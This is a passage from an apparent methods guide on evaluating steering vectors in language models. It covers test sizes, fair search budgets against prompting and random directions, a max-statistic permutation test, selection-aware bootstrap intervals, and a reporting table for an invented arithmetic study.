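The number of questions a researcher needs depends on the differences she wants to detect. If two settings disagree on a fifth of the answers, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(0.2/n). For a true difference to be twice that size, she needs about:

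- 20 questions for a difference of 20 points
- 80 questions for a difference of 10 points
- 320 questions for a difference of 5 points

By this measure, the 60 selection problems in *RealControlBench* could reliably separate only settings that differ by at least about 12 points. For AUSteer's quick search, 100 examples were enough, probably because so many of its settings were about equally good. A researcher who can't use more questions per behaviour can choose one setting for several behaviours, based on all their questions combined.

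### The same search for prompts and random directions

When every method gets the same number of tries on the same validation questions, no method gains an advantage from a larger search. For prompting, a try is a different wording, and for a random-direction control, it is a run of the same grid with a random vector.

Cai and colleagues kept tuning and test questions separate in only part of their study. When they steered models to follow instructions such as answering in lowercase, they chose each steering method's setting on the same 200 questions they used to report results, and they didn't tune the prompt. This gave steering an advantage, but prompting still scored more than 55 points higher on average in every model, so their conclusion that prompting works better still holds.

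In another part of the study, Cai and colleagues had the models judge whether an agent's action was safe, and they scored the whole grid of layers and strengths on the test actions. The best steering method beat prompting by 1.4 points in Qwen (4 of 288 actions) and 2.3 points in Gemma (3 of 133). Steering's larger search could easily explain these leads.

Random directions need their own search because some of them improve the target task. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) studies random changes to a model's weights and derives that the best of N changes gives an improvement proportional to √(log N). The best of 100 should therefore improve the target task about 1.4 times as much as the best of 10. The paper argues that the same theory applies to steering directions.

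Kirtane and Huang also ran the same search with random vectors on XNLI, and their own vectors scored only 0.19 to 1.29 points higher, depending on the model. They explain that a search can partly adapt even a random direction to the task.

Kelkar and colleagues compared each role vector with ten random vectors at the same coefficient. In Qwen, the three main role vectors reduced sycophancy by 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than the average random vector. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who kept the best random vector would probably have matched at least two of the three roles. In Gemma, the role vectors beat the random average by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations, which is much stronger evidence that the direction matters.

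A full search for one random vector takes as many steered runs as the original sweep. Reducing the grid with d′ first lowers the number of runs needed.

### Testing the best score in a grid

A researcher may have already run her sweep on the only questions available. She can still test whether the highest gain is larger than luck would produce, using a permutation test on the maximum:

1. For each question and configuration, record +1 if steering repaired a wrong answer, −1 if it spoiled a right one, and 0 otherwise.
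2. Average these values over the questions to get each configuration's gain, and note the highest gain in the grid.
3. Toss a coin for each question. If it lands heads, reverse the signs of that question's values in every configuration.
4. Compute the gains again and note the new highest one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times, and count how often the new highest gain is at least as large as the original one. That share is the p-value.

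If steering has no effect on accuracy, it is as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, so the data would be equally likely with these changes reversed. Tossing one coin per question, rather than one per answer, to decide whether to reverse the changes preserves the overlap between similar configurations. The test needs only the saved answers, so it takes seconds.

On 50 questions, a single configuration fixed in advance needs a gain of about 10 points to be significant at the 5% level. The best of 100 configurations needs about 21 points if their noise is independent, or 17 if it has a correlation of 0.75. On 500 questions, these two thresholds for the best of 100 fall to 6.6 and 5.4 points.

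Passing this test shows that at least one configuration probably helps, but the highest gain is still inflated. The test also doesn't show that the constructed direction matters, since a random one might help too. To test the direction, the researcher can build vectors with shuffled labels, as Raj did, and repeat the whole search for each one. With 19 shuffled vectors, the constructed vector passes at the 5% level if its best gain is higher than the best gain of every shuffled vector. That takes 2,090 extra runs with a grid of 110 configurations, or 285 with a grid of 15.

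Holm's method, which Kelkar and colleagues used, is a simpler correction that suits a short list of separate comparisons. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on. It doesn't account for overlap between tests, so it is stricter than necessary when many settings behave alike.

### Intervals that include the choice

An ordinary 95% interval from the test set describes the uncertainty in the chosen configuration's gain. It doesn't include how much the result would change if the researcher repeated the search with other validation questions. If she claims the gain for her whole method, including its tuning, she needs a wider interval that accounts for this variation.

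In the earlier grid, one configuration gains 12 points and the other 99 gain nothing. With 50 validation questions, the search finds the good one 29% of the time, so the true gain of the chosen configuration has a standard deviation of 5.4 points over repeated searches. Testing on 500 questions adds noise with a standard deviation of only 2.0 points. The combined standard deviation is 5.8 points, nearly three times the figure an ordinary confidence interval is based on.

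To estimate this variation from saved answers, the researcher can:

1. Draw a new validation set at random from the old one, with some questions repeated and others missing, and choose the best configuration on it.
2. Draw a new test set in the same way, and compute that configuration's gain.
3. Repeat both steps 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

The range is approximate because redrawing adds noise to questions that are already a random sample. Computing it also requires one set of questions for choosing the layer, strength and token positions and a separate set for scoring, because using the same questions for both inflates every redrawn gain.

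*Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) reports that intervals designed for nested cross-validation contained the true error more often than ordinary intervals did, but they varied a lot and tended to be too wide on small samples.

### Two objections

A steering vector often needs few examples, so even a small dataset can leave enough questions for both choosing the settings and testing them. Ye and colleagues, for example, used 16 prompts per target. If the vectors come from other data, rotating which questions are used for choosing and which for testing lets every remaining question count toward the result without extra compute.

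The objection is stronger when there are fewer than about 100 questions in total. It may then be better to use them all for the test and fix one setting in advance, choosing the layer by d′ and the coefficient by a coherence limit.

If the differences between layers are large, a separate validation set will identify the same layers as the test set. Herbster and colleagues justified using a small set in their sweep by arguing that these differences are too large for noise to matter. That is plausible for the layer, since all three of their methods restored honesty best at around layer 26 of 80. But they could have swept on 20 of their 112 honesty scenarios and reported results on the other 92, which would have increased the uncertainty by only about a tenth.

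They also checked their settings by other measures, such as how closely the steered answers resembled those of a model told to be honest. Such checks can reveal a flaw in the judge model's ratings, but if they use the same test prompts, the settings may still have scored well by chance.

### What to report

A reader needs the information below to judge how much selection could have affected a result. The example is an invented study of arithmetic word problems.

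| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question sets | 150 problems for building vectors, 150 for choosing, 300 for the test; reworded versions of a problem kept in the same set |
| Settings tried | The 3 layers with the highest d′ out of 22, 5 coefficients, 1 set of injection positions: 15 configurations |
| Rule for choosing, and when it was fixed | Highest validation accuracy with at least 95% readable answers; fixed before the search |
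| Chosen configuration | Layer 15, coefficient 2, last token of the prompt; not at the edge of the coefficient range |
| Validation gain | 10.7 points (from 91 to 107 right out of 150) |
| Test gain | 7.0 points (from 180 to 201 right out of 300; 36 answers repaired, 15 spoiled) |
| 95% interval | 2.4 to 11.6 points for this configuration; 1.2 to 11.9 with the choice repeated |
| Random directions | 5 vectors of matched length, each with the same 15-configuration search; average test gain 0.5 points, highest 2.3 |
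| Prompting | 15 wordings compared on the same validation problems; the best gained 5.0 points on the test |
| Runs on the test set | 8: unsteered, steered, prompted and 5 random |
| Ideas tried and dropped | Averaging over all prompt tokens to build the vector, dropped after a trial on 20 training problems |

The researcher can claim a gain of about 7 points over the unsteered model. The random vectors gained much less after the same search, so most of the gain probably comes from the direction she built. She can't claim that steering beats prompting, because steering leads by only 2 points, or six problems. If the two methods disagree on a fifth of the problems, that lead is less than one standard deviation.
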